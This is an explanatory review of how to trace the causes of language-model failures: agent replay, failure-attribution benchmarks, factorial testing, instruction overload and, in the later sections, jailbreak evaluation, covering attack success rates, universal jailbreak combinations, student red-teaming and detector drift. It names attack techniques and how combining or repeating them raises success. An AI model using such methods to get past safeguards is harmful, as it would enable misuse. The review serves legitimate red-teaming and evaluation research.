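Replays are harder with language models. Testing every combination of ten suspected causes takes 1,024 versions of a message, and each version needs several runs because the model may answer it differently each time. Someone also has to list the suspected causes. In Sharma's simulation, a method that could change only the agent's own actions attributed every loss caused by a faulty message to the agent, because it could not identify any other cause. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also replay real conversations, but to forecast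 failure rates rather than explain individual failures.

For agents, a replay has to restore the files, tools and programs the agent was using as well as the text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames part of an agent's history for a failure to support the claim by restarting the agent from a saved state with that part changed. In one experiment, they restored identical snapshots of 24 states, and the copies always agreed with one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the snapshots left out the position of the random number generator. Restoring that position removed every difference, but a developer who compared only the copies with one another would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reports of a measured check of this kind for earlier replay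 methods. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), for instance, reruns an agent from a changed step and uses Shapley values to handle interactions, but its validation used synthetic examples with known causes.

### Finding the cause in an agent's log

Having a language model read the log of a failed run and identify what went wrong would save people a lot of work. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

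Results have improved since then. *FALAT* (2026), which searches a log by following the dependencies between steps, found the right step in 46.0% of the shorter, automatically generated logs and 29.1% of the longer ones from a hand-built system. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) tried a range of models on Who&When and found no consistent gain from size or capability, so using a bigger model does not seem to be enough on its own.

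Fuller logs help more. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not everything they read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with the agents' complete inputs. Its method found the right step in 30% of them, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. Letting the method rerun the system raised this to only 33%, a disappointing result for replays, though it reran only the steps it already suspected from reading the log.

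The difficulty may arise partly because agents recover from many of their mistakes. *VERSE* (2026) inserted single faults into 297 successful runs, and only 35.7% of the 3,868 altered runs failed. An agent's log can therefore contain several errors that did no harm. When *VERSE* inserted two faults at once, 81.0% of runs failed. Readers in that study were much better at identifying the kind of failure than its location.

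The right answer is also not always clear. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, while Chen and colleagues blame the last missed chance to recover. If one agent invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent and Chen and colleagues the second. A method could therefore give the same answer on both benchmarks and be right on only one.

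Inserting a known error avoids that problem, but a high score may then reflect skill at spotting insertions, which real failures don't contain. Who&When Pro, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, has 12,326 failed runs, each made by adding one error to a successful run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that a simple classifier that reads one step's reasoning at a time can pick out the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from the two systems that record reasoning. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of the runs from one of those systems. The inserted errors evidently leave traces in the text that the classifier can detect.

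*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to expect a failure to have a single cause. Three experts independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked only 16.2%, and just one expert marked 56.1%. The researchers then asked models to rank the steps and compared the rankings with the experts' votes. On the longer logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, against 0.13 for a random ranking. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are.

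This is probably right to some extent, though the scores use a different scale and can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. A failure given several labels may still have had only one cause. If three experts mark three different steps, they may have found three causes, or two of them may be wrong, and only a replay could show which.

Developers may not need every attribution to be right. In the hand-built system that Zhang and colleagues studied, all three of their methods identified the agent most often at fault, even though they got many individual cases wrong. That is enough to decide which agent to work on first, provided the wrong attributions are not all to the same agent.

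## The case for testing causes in combination

A third approach is a factorial design, in which the tester tries combinations of several possible causes. These factors can be almost anything that fits in a prompt, from jailbreak techniques to keywords that make a model hallucinate. If a strict format and a hurried tone can each be present or absent, every message has four versions: plain, strict format only, hurry only, and both. Comparing them shows what each factor does alone and whether its effect changes when the other is present. Because the tester decides which messages are hurried, hurry and strict formats are no longer correlated as they are in logs, so the effect of one isn't mistaken for the effect of the other.

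Factorial designs also use every input to estimate each factor's effect. Suppose a tester has 1,600 inputs and three factors. Changing one factor at a time requires a baseline group and three others, each with 400 inputs, so the tester estimates each effect by comparing 400 inputs with another 400. A factorial design divides the inputs among eight combinations, with 200 in each. Each factor is present in half of the inputs, so each comparison is between 800 inputs and another 800. However, this comparison measures the factor's average effect across the settings of the other two, rather than its effect on a plain message.

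### Four ways to combine two effects

Whether two causes interact depends on the rule for predicting their joint effect. In the earlier invented example, a model fails on 1% of inputs with neither cause, 5% with only A and 4% with only B. Four common rules give these predictions for inputs with both:

| Rule | Calculation | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Add the effects | 1% + 4 points + 3 points | 8% |
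| Treat the causes as independent | 1 − (0.95 × 0.96 ÷ 0.99) | 7.9% |
| Add the log-odds | odds of 0.0101 × 5.21 × 4.125 = 0.217 | 17.8% |
| Multiply the risk ratios | 1% × 5 × 4 | 20% |

The first rule is the one used so far. The second treats the baseline, A and B as three separate sources of failure, and an input passes only if none of them makes it fail. Without either cause, 99% of inputs pass. With A alone, 95% pass, so 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 96%, of the inputs that would otherwise have passed still pass. For B, the figure is about 97%. Multiplying 99% by both figures gives the result with both causes present, which is that 92.1% of inputs pass and 7.9% fail.

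Odds are the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing. At baseline they are 1 to 99, or 0.0101. A multiplies them by 5.21 and B by 4.125, so both together give odds of 0.217, which is a failure rate of 0.217 ÷ 1.217, or 17.8%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, hence the name. A makes failure five times as likely and B makes it four times as likely, so under the last rule both together make it twenty times as likely.

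An observed rate of 30% exceeds all four predictions, so A and B strengthen each other under any of these rules. A rate of 15% would exceed only the first two, so one researcher could report that A and B strengthen each other and another could report that they weaken each other, using the same data.

The right rule for combining the effects of several causes depends on the question. Addition suits prevalence, because prevalence is a sum. The independence rule suits testing whether two causes work separately. Log-odds are useful when rates are high, because they can't predict failure rates above 100%, as adding the rates can. They may also be closer to how language models work. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) measured how small cues in a prompt shift a model's output, and found that the effects of several cues mostly add on the log-odds scale.

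A common mistake is to claim an interaction whenever a combination is worse than each of its parts. Even when the effects simply add, the combined 8% is worse than either 5% or 4%. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in studies of bias against people with two particular identities. They made 150 artificial datasets in which each identity had its own effect and no two interacted. The usual test wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 subgroups per dataset, while a comparison with the sum of the separate effects flagged an average of 0.09. Applied to the answers of 13 real models, their method flagged an average of 3.0% of subgroups.

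### Format, persona and urgency together

Jadhav and colleagues tested 27 programming prompts in a full factorial design, with three constraints at three levels each. The output format was free-form, JSON or XML. The persona was either omitted, a generic developer, or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience. For urgency, the prompt included nothing, a moderate request for care, or an emergency in which a live system had failed and the user's job was at risk. Five OpenAI models gave 22,140 answers in all.

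Eight of the 27 prompts contain all three constraints. For each, Jadhav and colleagues took the score on the plain prompt, added the three separate effects, and compared the total with the actual score:

| Model | Score on the plain prompt | Average difference from the prediction | Prompts more than 2 points below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | −7.6 points | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | −4.2 points | 5 of 8 |
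| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | +1.7 points | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | +1.3 points | 2 of 8 |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | – | – |

The paper gives the loss in the GPT-4o family as 3 to 12 points, but that is the range for GPT-4o-mini alone. GPT-4o ranged from 8.5 points below the prediction to 0.6 above it. The paper also calls the difference a three-way interaction, although the difference includes any interactions between pairs of constraints.

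The largest shortfall, 12.2 points, occurred when GPT-4o-mini's prompt combined JSON output, a senior developer persona and moderate urgency. The published percentages imply that the model solved 121 of the 164 problems with the plain prompt. JSON alone added 9, moderate urgency alone added 14, and the senior persona alone took away 4. Adding these effects predicts 140 solved problems, but the model solved 120. Adding log-odds instead gives nearly the same prediction, about 139.

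Some of this shortfall may be due to overlap. If JSON and urgency help with the same problems, their gains can't simply be added together, because a model can solve each problem only once. But even if all 9 of JSON's gains were among urgency's 14, the model should have solved about 131, so the constraints probably interfered with each other.

The figures also imply that the generic persona alone brought GPT-4o-mini down to 70.1%, as low as any of the 27 prompts. A single-cause test of this model would therefore have found a prompt at least as bad as any combination. But it would not have shown that the gains from JSON and urgency disappear when a prompt uses both.

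It is hard to tell whether the interactions are statistically significant, because the published tests compare pairs of prompts, not the interactions themselves. One test compares GPT-4o-mini's best prompt with one constraint and its worst with three. The odds ratio suggests that the model solved 22 problems only with the first prompt and 6 only with the second (p = 0.004). Picking the best of one group and the worst of another exaggerates the difference. A fairer comparison, between JSON alone and JSON with a persona and urgency added, gives p = 0.076. For GPT-4o, the most significant result compares moderate urgency alone with JSON plus a generic persona, which share no constraint. Each model has 351 possible pairs of prompts, and Jadhav and colleagues mention no correction for multiple comparisons.

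Another weakness is that all eight predictions for a model depend on the same plain score, so the eight shortfalls are not independent confirmations. Each separate effect is a difference from the plain score, so the prediction equals the sum of the three single-constraint scores minus twice the plain score. If GPT-4o-mini had solved six more problems with the plain prompt, its average shortfall would have almost disappeared. Each model also gave only one answer to each version of a problem, always choosing the most likely next word, so there is no measure of how much the scores would vary if the wording changed slightly.

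The reasoning model o3-mini shows how much a score on the plain prompt alone can mislead. It averaged 59.8% on that prompt, but 88.6% when the prompt required JSON and 88.1% when it required XML. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a required format gives the model a useful template. But o3-mini scored at least 77% on every prompt except the plain one, including those that added only a persona or only urgency, so the low score may come from the plain prompt itself or from how they extracted code from the answers. They left o3-mini out of the interaction analysis because its separate effects were 20 to 30 points each, and adding three of them to 59.8% would give a score well above 100%.

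They also recommend XML over JSON, partly because JSON produced larger shortfalls. JSON's average shortfall was larger for GPT-4o-mini (10.7 points, versus 4.6 for XML) but smaller for GPT-4o (1.1 versus 7.3). XML still seems the better choice for both models, since its scores with all three constraints were higher. The score matters more to a developer than the shortfall, and a combination with a large negative interaction can still score highest.

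Prompts with more constraints are also longer, and the experiment did not use neutral filler to match their length, so it can't separate the effect of more constraints from the effect of longer prompts. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old by now, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models.

### Two causes in newer models

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, using ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small, older models. They rewrote prompts as beginners in English from eight language backgrounds might write them, added typos at three rates, and tested each change alone and both together on six benchmarks.

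On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, heavy typing errors lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 19 points in standard English but only about 6 in non-native English. The non-native English had already lowered its accuracy by about 21 points, so the model had fewer right answers left to lose. For ChatGPT-5.2, the two effects are almost additive. In the table of accuracies from Liu and colleagues, heavy typing errors lowered its accuracy by 4.9 points in standard English and an average of 4.4 in non-native English. The table does not support their claim that ChatGPT-5.2 behaved much like Llama-3-8B, with a joint loss 10.8 points smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

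The same model showed different patterns on two other benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4o, the joint loss was larger than the sum of the separate losses by an average of 0.21, from a starting score of 4.40. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, the joint loss was 8.4 points smaller than the sum. These figures come from the same analysis as the doubtful MMLU figure, so they need some caution. If they are right, two causes can strengthen each other on one task and weaken each other on another in the same model.

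The order of the changes can matter too. *Brittlebench* (2026) applied pairs of changes to prompts for Qwen3-8B, and some pairs did substantially more damage in one order than in the other. An ordinary factorial design has only one cell for each combination of changes, so it can't show this difference.

### Many instructions at once

Instructions are convenient factors because a tester can keep adding them to a prompt and check each one with a program. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, attached between one and ten compatible instructions, such as including a keyword or using only lower case, to each of 216 writing tasks. They tried to predict how often a model would follow all the instructions by multiplying the success rates for the separate instructions, which is the independence rule with no baseline failures.

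Predictions based on success rates from single-instruction prompts were off by an average of 34 percentage points at ten instructions. When the success rates came from prompts that also contained ten instructions, the predictions were off by only 2 points. So models followed each instruction less reliably when there were others, but failing one instruction had little to do with failing another. A tester can learn these lower rates only by running the instructions together. Harada and colleagues found an extreme case in a second benchmark, on writing code. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only instruction, and 20% of the time when there were five others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 97% and 2%.

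Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with up to 12 constraints and found a similar pattern. Each added constraint reduced the average success rate per constraint to about 92% of its previous value. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time and met all eight 5.7% of the time. (If the constraints were independent, a model with a 41% success rate on each would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time, but 41% is an average across models, and the strong ones probably account for most of the complete successes.) GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven constraints it met all of them less than half the time.

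Failures on different constraints were weakly correlated, at 0.07 on average. The main exceptions were pairs that depend on the same feature of the answer, such as the number of sentences. Vasileva concludes that the collapse comes from the accumulation of constraints, not from conflicts between particular ones. But the program that generated the prompts discarded combinations that were impossible to satisfy, including about 98% of those with 12 constraints, so clashing constraints were less likely to appear together.

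Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested all 231 pairs of 22 instructions for clashes. Fifteen pairs are impossible to satisfy, such as writing at most 50 words and at least 150. Of the other 216, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did significantly worse than the independence rule predicts on 26 and significantly better on 42. It always followed the instructions to write exactly five bullet points and to include a section headed "Assumptions" when given each alone, but never followed both when given them together. By contrast, it cited sources more reliably when another instruction required a section where they could go. The share of possible pairs that clash is uncertain, because the paper's estimate of about 12% falls outside its own confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%.

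However, clashes between pairs don't explain the overall decline. GPT-5-mini had the fewest clashes, with 23 among the possible pairs, but it followed only 20% of instructions when given 20, compared with 60% for Sonnet 4.6. Some of the decline was inevitable, because the impossible pairs prevent any answer from following more than 18 of the 22 instructions.

*Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored answers to prompts with 10 to 500 instructions, each requiring a keyword. All 24 model configurations followed at least 92% of the instructions when there were 10, but only 7% to 69% when there were 500. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that compliance dropped in nearly all models beyond 15 constraints. With 15 or fewer, compliance seemed to depend more on which constraints occurred together.

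A regular decline makes prediction easier. Harada and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that used only the number of instructions. When trained on prompts with up to nine instructions, it predicted the rate of complete success at ten instructions to within 3 points on average, but it was off by 15 points when trained on prompts with up to five.

### Repairs that seem to make things worse

Interactions can also mislead a developer who fixes one cause at a time. In 2023, Li and colleagues described a "Whac-A-Mole" effect in image classifiers, in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on another. Each picture in their image set, UrbanCars, combines a car, a background and another object, and a model can use either of the last two as a shortcut to identify the type of car (*Inference Dynamics*, 2026).

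Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation in which the reliance on the second shortcut need not increase at all. Imagine that the car itself gives a classifier 2 units of evidence for the right answer. The background is worth another 2 and the object 3, but either counts against the right answer if it is misleading. The classifier is right when the total is above zero. A developer then trains it to ignore backgrounds:

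| Picture | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither clue misleading | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Misleading background | 2 − 2 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Misleading object | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both misleading | 2 − 2 − 3 = −3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The classifier now fails on pictures with a misleading object. The object counts for as much as before, but the background no longer helps outweigh it. A developer who tested only one misleading clue at a time would see a new failure and might undo the repair. But in the full table, the worst total has improved from −3 to −1.

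Alavi proves that, in a simplified linear model, removing more shortcuts can harm particular groups of images but never lowers accuracy on the worst group. Neural networks trained on images with planted shortcuts showed the same pattern. To test combinations of real shortcuts, a developer would first have to know what the shortcuts are.

### The cost of testing combinations

Each added two-level factor doubles the number of combinations, so k factors give 2^k combinations. Five factors are still manageable, and *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of one change to the system message and four changes to the user's wording.

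Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring an average effect. An interaction between two causes is a difference between two differences, and with equal groups its standard error is about twice that of an average effect. A tester therefore needs about four times as many inputs to measure it equally precisely. In the example where the joint failure rate is 30%, the interaction on the additive scale is 22 points. With 200 inputs in each of the four cells, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so a 5-point interaction could easily go unnoticed.

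A fractional factorial design saves effort by running only some of the cells. Add a third factor, C, that has no effect at all, and run four of the eight versions:

| Version | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| A only | 5% |
| B only | 4% |
| C only | 1% |
| A, B and C | 30% |

To estimate C's effect, the tester compares the two versions that contain it, which average 15.5%, with the two that don't, which average 4.5%. The apparent 11-point effect comes entirely from the interaction between A and B, because the only version with both also contains C. Statisticians call this aliasing. Larger fractions are safer. With five factors, a suitable set of 16 versions can separate every average effect and every two-factor interaction, if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. The same separation for ten factors takes 128 versions instead of 1,024.

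Covering arrays need far fewer tests, but they are designed only to find failures. A pairwise covering array is a set of tests in which every pair of settings appears at least once. The four versions above form one, since each pair of factors appears with both present, both absent, and each one alone. Six tests are enough for ten two-level factors. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values. The device has 10^20 combinations of settings, but one tool covers every pair in 180 tests.

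Pairwise arrays can miss failures that depend on three conditions. If a model failed only when A and B were present and C was absent, none of the four versions would reveal it. Pairwise arrays are also less reliable with language models than with ordinary software, because a model may fail only some of the time. If it fails on 30% of inputs with a certain pair, a single test of that pair has a 70% chance of missing the problem, and it takes nine tests to bring that chance below 5%. When a test fails, the tester still has to remove some settings and run it again to find the cause, because with ten factors each test contains 45 pairs of settings.

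### How many conditions a failure needs

Testing every pair of conditions would be enough if real failures never needed more than two. Software engineers have collected data on how many conditions it takes to make ordinary programs fail. Kuhn (2012) gives the example of a device that failed when its altitude setting was zero and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. The faulty code was inside two nested "if" statements, so a test had to meet both conditions to reach it.

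Such failures seem to be typical. Kuhn and colleagues reviewed earlier work on 15 years of medical device recalls, where 109 of 342 reports had enough detail to count the conditions behind the failure. Testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of those faults, and the hardest needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues then analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, and across all the software they reviewed, no failure needed more than four to six conditions. Testing pairs was not always enough. In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, it found over 80% of two kinds of bugs but only about half of two others.

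NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors. In the example with 20 inputs, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering all combinations of four would take around 20,000 tests. That is feasible when a program can generate and check the tests automatically.

The rule may not hold for language models. The data cover only failures that somebody noticed and could explain, and about two thirds of the device recalls had too little detail to include. A failure that needs ten conditions at once would seldom occur, and people might not work out what caused it. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that their approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and a conversation is a sequence of events.

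The results on multiple instructions suggest that a language model can become gradually less reliable with each added constraint, whereas ordinary software often fails because a few conditions lead it to a faulty line of code. GPT-5.5 met both constraints in most of Vasileva's two-constraint prompts but failed more than half of the seven-constraint prompts. Pairwise testing is a good way to find a clash between two constraints, like the one between five bullet points and a section of assumptions. To detect a gradual decline, testers also have to vary the number of constraints.

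### From combinations to real use

Brunswik's complaint about lost correlations applies to the averages from factorial experiments. In the two-cause example, A raises the failure rate by 4 points without B and by 26 points with B, so an experiment with equal groups gives an average effect of 15 points. In the invented figures for real use, a third of the inputs that contain A also contain B, so the average effect of A across all inputs that contain it is 11.3 points.

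Reporting a failure rate for each combination avoids this problem, because a tester can weight each rate by how often that combination occurs in real use. Logs are the better source for those frequencies, but experiments are better for measuring the failure rates of combinations too rare to study in logs.

Multiplying a cause's failure rate in tests by its frequency in real use gives a good estimate of failures only if the test inputs resemble real ones in other respects that matter. Wrappers led to failure far more often in Lee and Kang's Markdown tests than in answers to real requests, so this calculation would have overestimated the number of failures more than fivefold.

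## Evidence from jailbreak evaluations

Weighting failure rates by how often each combination occurs also assumes that these frequencies will stay roughly the same. That is reasonable for hurry and strict formats, which people combine without meaning to. But people attempting jailbreaks combine causes on purpose and keep the combinations that work. A combination may occur once in ten million conversations today, and thousands of people may use it tomorrow because someone posts it on a forum. Once the developer blocks it, they will move on to another. Its frequency in past logs is therefore a poor guide to the harm it could do.

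Choosing combinations well makes a large difference to whether jailbreaks succeed. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by an experienced tester on four leading models of July 2026. They called a combination universal if it obtained harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

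| Model | Universal among random combinations | Universal among expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

The zeros are encouraging for the last two models, but they don't rule out universal jailbreaks. If 0.3% of the 100 million combinations were universal, there would be 300,000 of them, and a random sample of 1,000 combinations would still have a 5% chance of including none. The automatic grader also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked. Timm and colleagues didn't test attacks that adapt to a model's replies.

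### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate sounds like a share of attacks, but as *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out, it is really a share of harmful requests, and a tester may count a request as a success if any one of many attempts works. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance, then

chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − 0.99^K.

This is 1% for one attempt, 60% for 90 and 98% for 392.

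In one published comparison, a research team reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model, but it picked the best of 392 answers to each request for its own method and used only one answer for the rival. The Microsoft researchers who pointed this out also sent Llama 2 7B harmful requests with no jailbreak and generated 50 answers to each, with the sampling set to be very random. They got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

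The choice of grader can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, graded eight attacks on three small, older models in three ways. An attack that translates the request into a less widely spoken language scored 96.0%, the highest of the eight, when the grader only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7%, the lowest, when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

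Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing the number of attempts. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request led an attack based on a fictional story by 32 points when the rewriting attack could use up to 25 answers per request and the story attack only one. When both could use up to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, which may explain part of the change.

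A jailbreak test is flawed if its requests are harmless, even if the grading is perfect. One widely used set includes ten requests that supposedly break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Microsoft researchers judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the rules.

### Several variants of one attack

Most jailbreaks have settings that an attacker can change, and papers often report results only for the variant that worked best. Suppose an attack has three variants and each succeeds on 20 of 100 requests. A paper that reports only the best variant would give a success rate of 20%. If all three succeed on the same requests, an attacker who tries them all gets 20 harmful answers. If they succeed on entirely different requests, the attacker gets 60. If their successes are independent, all three fail on about 51% of the requests (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the attacker gets about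 49.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found a very similar pattern. They tested three templates for an attack in which one language model rewrites requests to another. After one round on the model Mistral-7B, the templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of 100 requests. At least one template succeeded on 48%, close to the 49% that would be expected if their successes were independent. After three rounds, the best template succeeded on 69% and at least one succeeded on 88%, compared with 93% expected under independence.

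Maple and colleagues therefore want papers to list the variants they tested and report the success rate of each, the best and mean rates, and two new measures:

variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) ÷ best rate

union coverage = share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds

In the invented example, variant sensitivity is 0 because all three variants do equally well, and union coverage is 49%. Maple and colleagues also tested 36 variants of an attack that teaches the model a code. On Mistral-7B, the best variant succeeded on 81% of requests and the average was 16%, so variant sensitivity was 0.80. Union coverage was 100%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best variant succeeded on only 17% of requests, but at least one variant succeeded on 43%.

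Maple and colleagues consider the best rate worth reporting, but argue that it describes only one variant and that others may succeed on different requests. Because an attacker can try several variants, union coverage seems a better measure of the worst case. Some researchers would say that the best rate is all a defender needs, because it shows what an attacker can do.

The case for variant sensitivity is weaker. An attacker has no reason to choose a variant at random, so the mean may not describe any attacker's chance of success. The measure also depends heavily on which variants the tester includes. Mistral-7B's figure falls from 0.80 to 0.19 if the calculation includes only the six variants at the most successful level of one setting. By the paper's definition, those six leave every letter of the request unchanged, so much of the 81% may reflect how readily Mistral-7B answers harmful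 requests.

Union coverage can also rise through repetition alone, because trying three variants means making three attempts. If every request has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, repeating one variant three times also gives 49% coverage. Maple and colleagues ran each variant once per request, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from variety and how much from repetition. A fairer test would compare three variants with three runs of the best one. The total matters to a defender either way, but only a gain from variety would be a reason to test more variants instead of running the same one again.

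### How people combine techniques

People trying to break a model's safeguards often mix techniques. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, and then labelled the techniques in 1,364 dialogues, giving most of them several labels. The attack succeeded in 185 of the 1,364 dialogues (13.6%).

Giarrusso and colleagues sorted the techniques into seven families. Success rates ranged from 9.4% for disguising the wording of a request to 17.2% for planting misleading material in the conversation. Students who used no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time. The difference between the highest and lowest of the seven rates would be barely statistically significant even if every dialogue were independent, and choosing the two extremes to compare exaggerates it.

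A dialogue that mixes persuasion with role play counts towards the success rates of both families, so these rates don't measure each family on its own. They also don't show that mixing helps. The most effective pair of techniques succeeded in 6 of 20 dialogues, or 30%, while all the mixed attacks that included one technique from that pair had a success rate of 31.1%. The students chose their own techniques, so harder tasks may also have led them to try more techniques.

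*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested 132 ordered pairs of weak jailbreak techniques on three models. Most pairs worked no better than the individual techniques did alone, but a few worked better.

The students differed from typical users. They were taking a university course on AI and robotics and had two hours to complete tasks that the researchers had set, such as making the model reveal a hidden word. Most chatbot users are not trying to attack the model, and the few who are have their own goals, may persist for weeks, and could lose their accounts. The study is good evidence that people combine techniques when they attack a model, but it can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

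### Detectors and changing attacks

Many companies screen prompts with a separate detector, which they can update more often than the model itself. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the first month of a collection of prompts from 2023 and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. When they retrained the detector every week on its own past decisions, it caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless prompts.

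The people who wrote these jailbreaks were trying to get past chatbots and had never encountered this detector, so the misses increased only because different jailbreaks became popular. An attacker who could test prompts on the detector and revise them might get many more past it. Retraining could also fail if a new kind of attack appeared, because the detector might label it harmless and then be trained on that wrong label.

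The collection contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues took about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from a website where people voted for the ones that worked, drawing ten for each day and favouring those with many votes or a fast-growing number of them. They added 900 from other sites. Because they chose the number of jailbreaks per day, the 17% share of jailbreaks in the collection is not an estimate of their share among real prompts.

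The harmless prompts came from a public collection of real chats, in which Piet and colleagues found another 54 jailbreaks, about 0.3% of the prompts. The true share was probably higher, because they checked only prompts that had led another model to give a toxic answer.

The share of prompts that are jailbreaks affects how useful a detector is. If a detector catches 99.8% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, 95% of its alerts on the assembled mix would be correct. If only 0.3% of prompts were jailbreaks, fewer than a quarter of its alerts would be correct.

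### From test results to expected damage

A regulator may want to know how much damage to expect from a model, but an attack success rate alone is not enough to estimate this. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could make the estimate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers people with little expertise who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

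The developer first hires testers to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how long they take to get past the safeguards. The testers keep their accounts throughout, because constant bans would make the testing slow and erratic. A second group of testers measures how long a banned user would need to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the first group's results.

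Experts then estimate how many attempts people make each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do. This gives

expected yearly damage = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success,

where the average takes account of how long different people persist.

The safeguards count as lost time in the calculation. Someone who spends 60 days on an attempt, 40 of them getting past the safeguards, has the same chance of success as someone who spends 20 days with an assistant that has no safeguards.

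Suppose that people make 100 attempts a year, and that half of them give up after 20 days and the other half after 60. With some invented chances of success, the results are:

| Situation | Chance of success after 20 days | Chance of success after 60 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 6 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 2% | 1 |

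The developer is responsible for the difference from the first row. With safeguards, the assistant adds half a success a year, and without them it would add 5.5. If each success did $100 million of damage, the added damage would be $50 million a year instead of $550 million. (The published formula for the risk with no assistant uses the chances for an unprotected one, which is evidently a misprint.)

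Measuring how long testers take to jailbreak a model avoids some problems with attack success rates. The measure includes all the time a tester spends, however many techniques or attempts the jailbreak takes. Testers can also look for the best combinations of techniques, as real attackers would. The result still depends on hiring testers at least as capable as the attackers and on choosing requests like the ones attackers would make.

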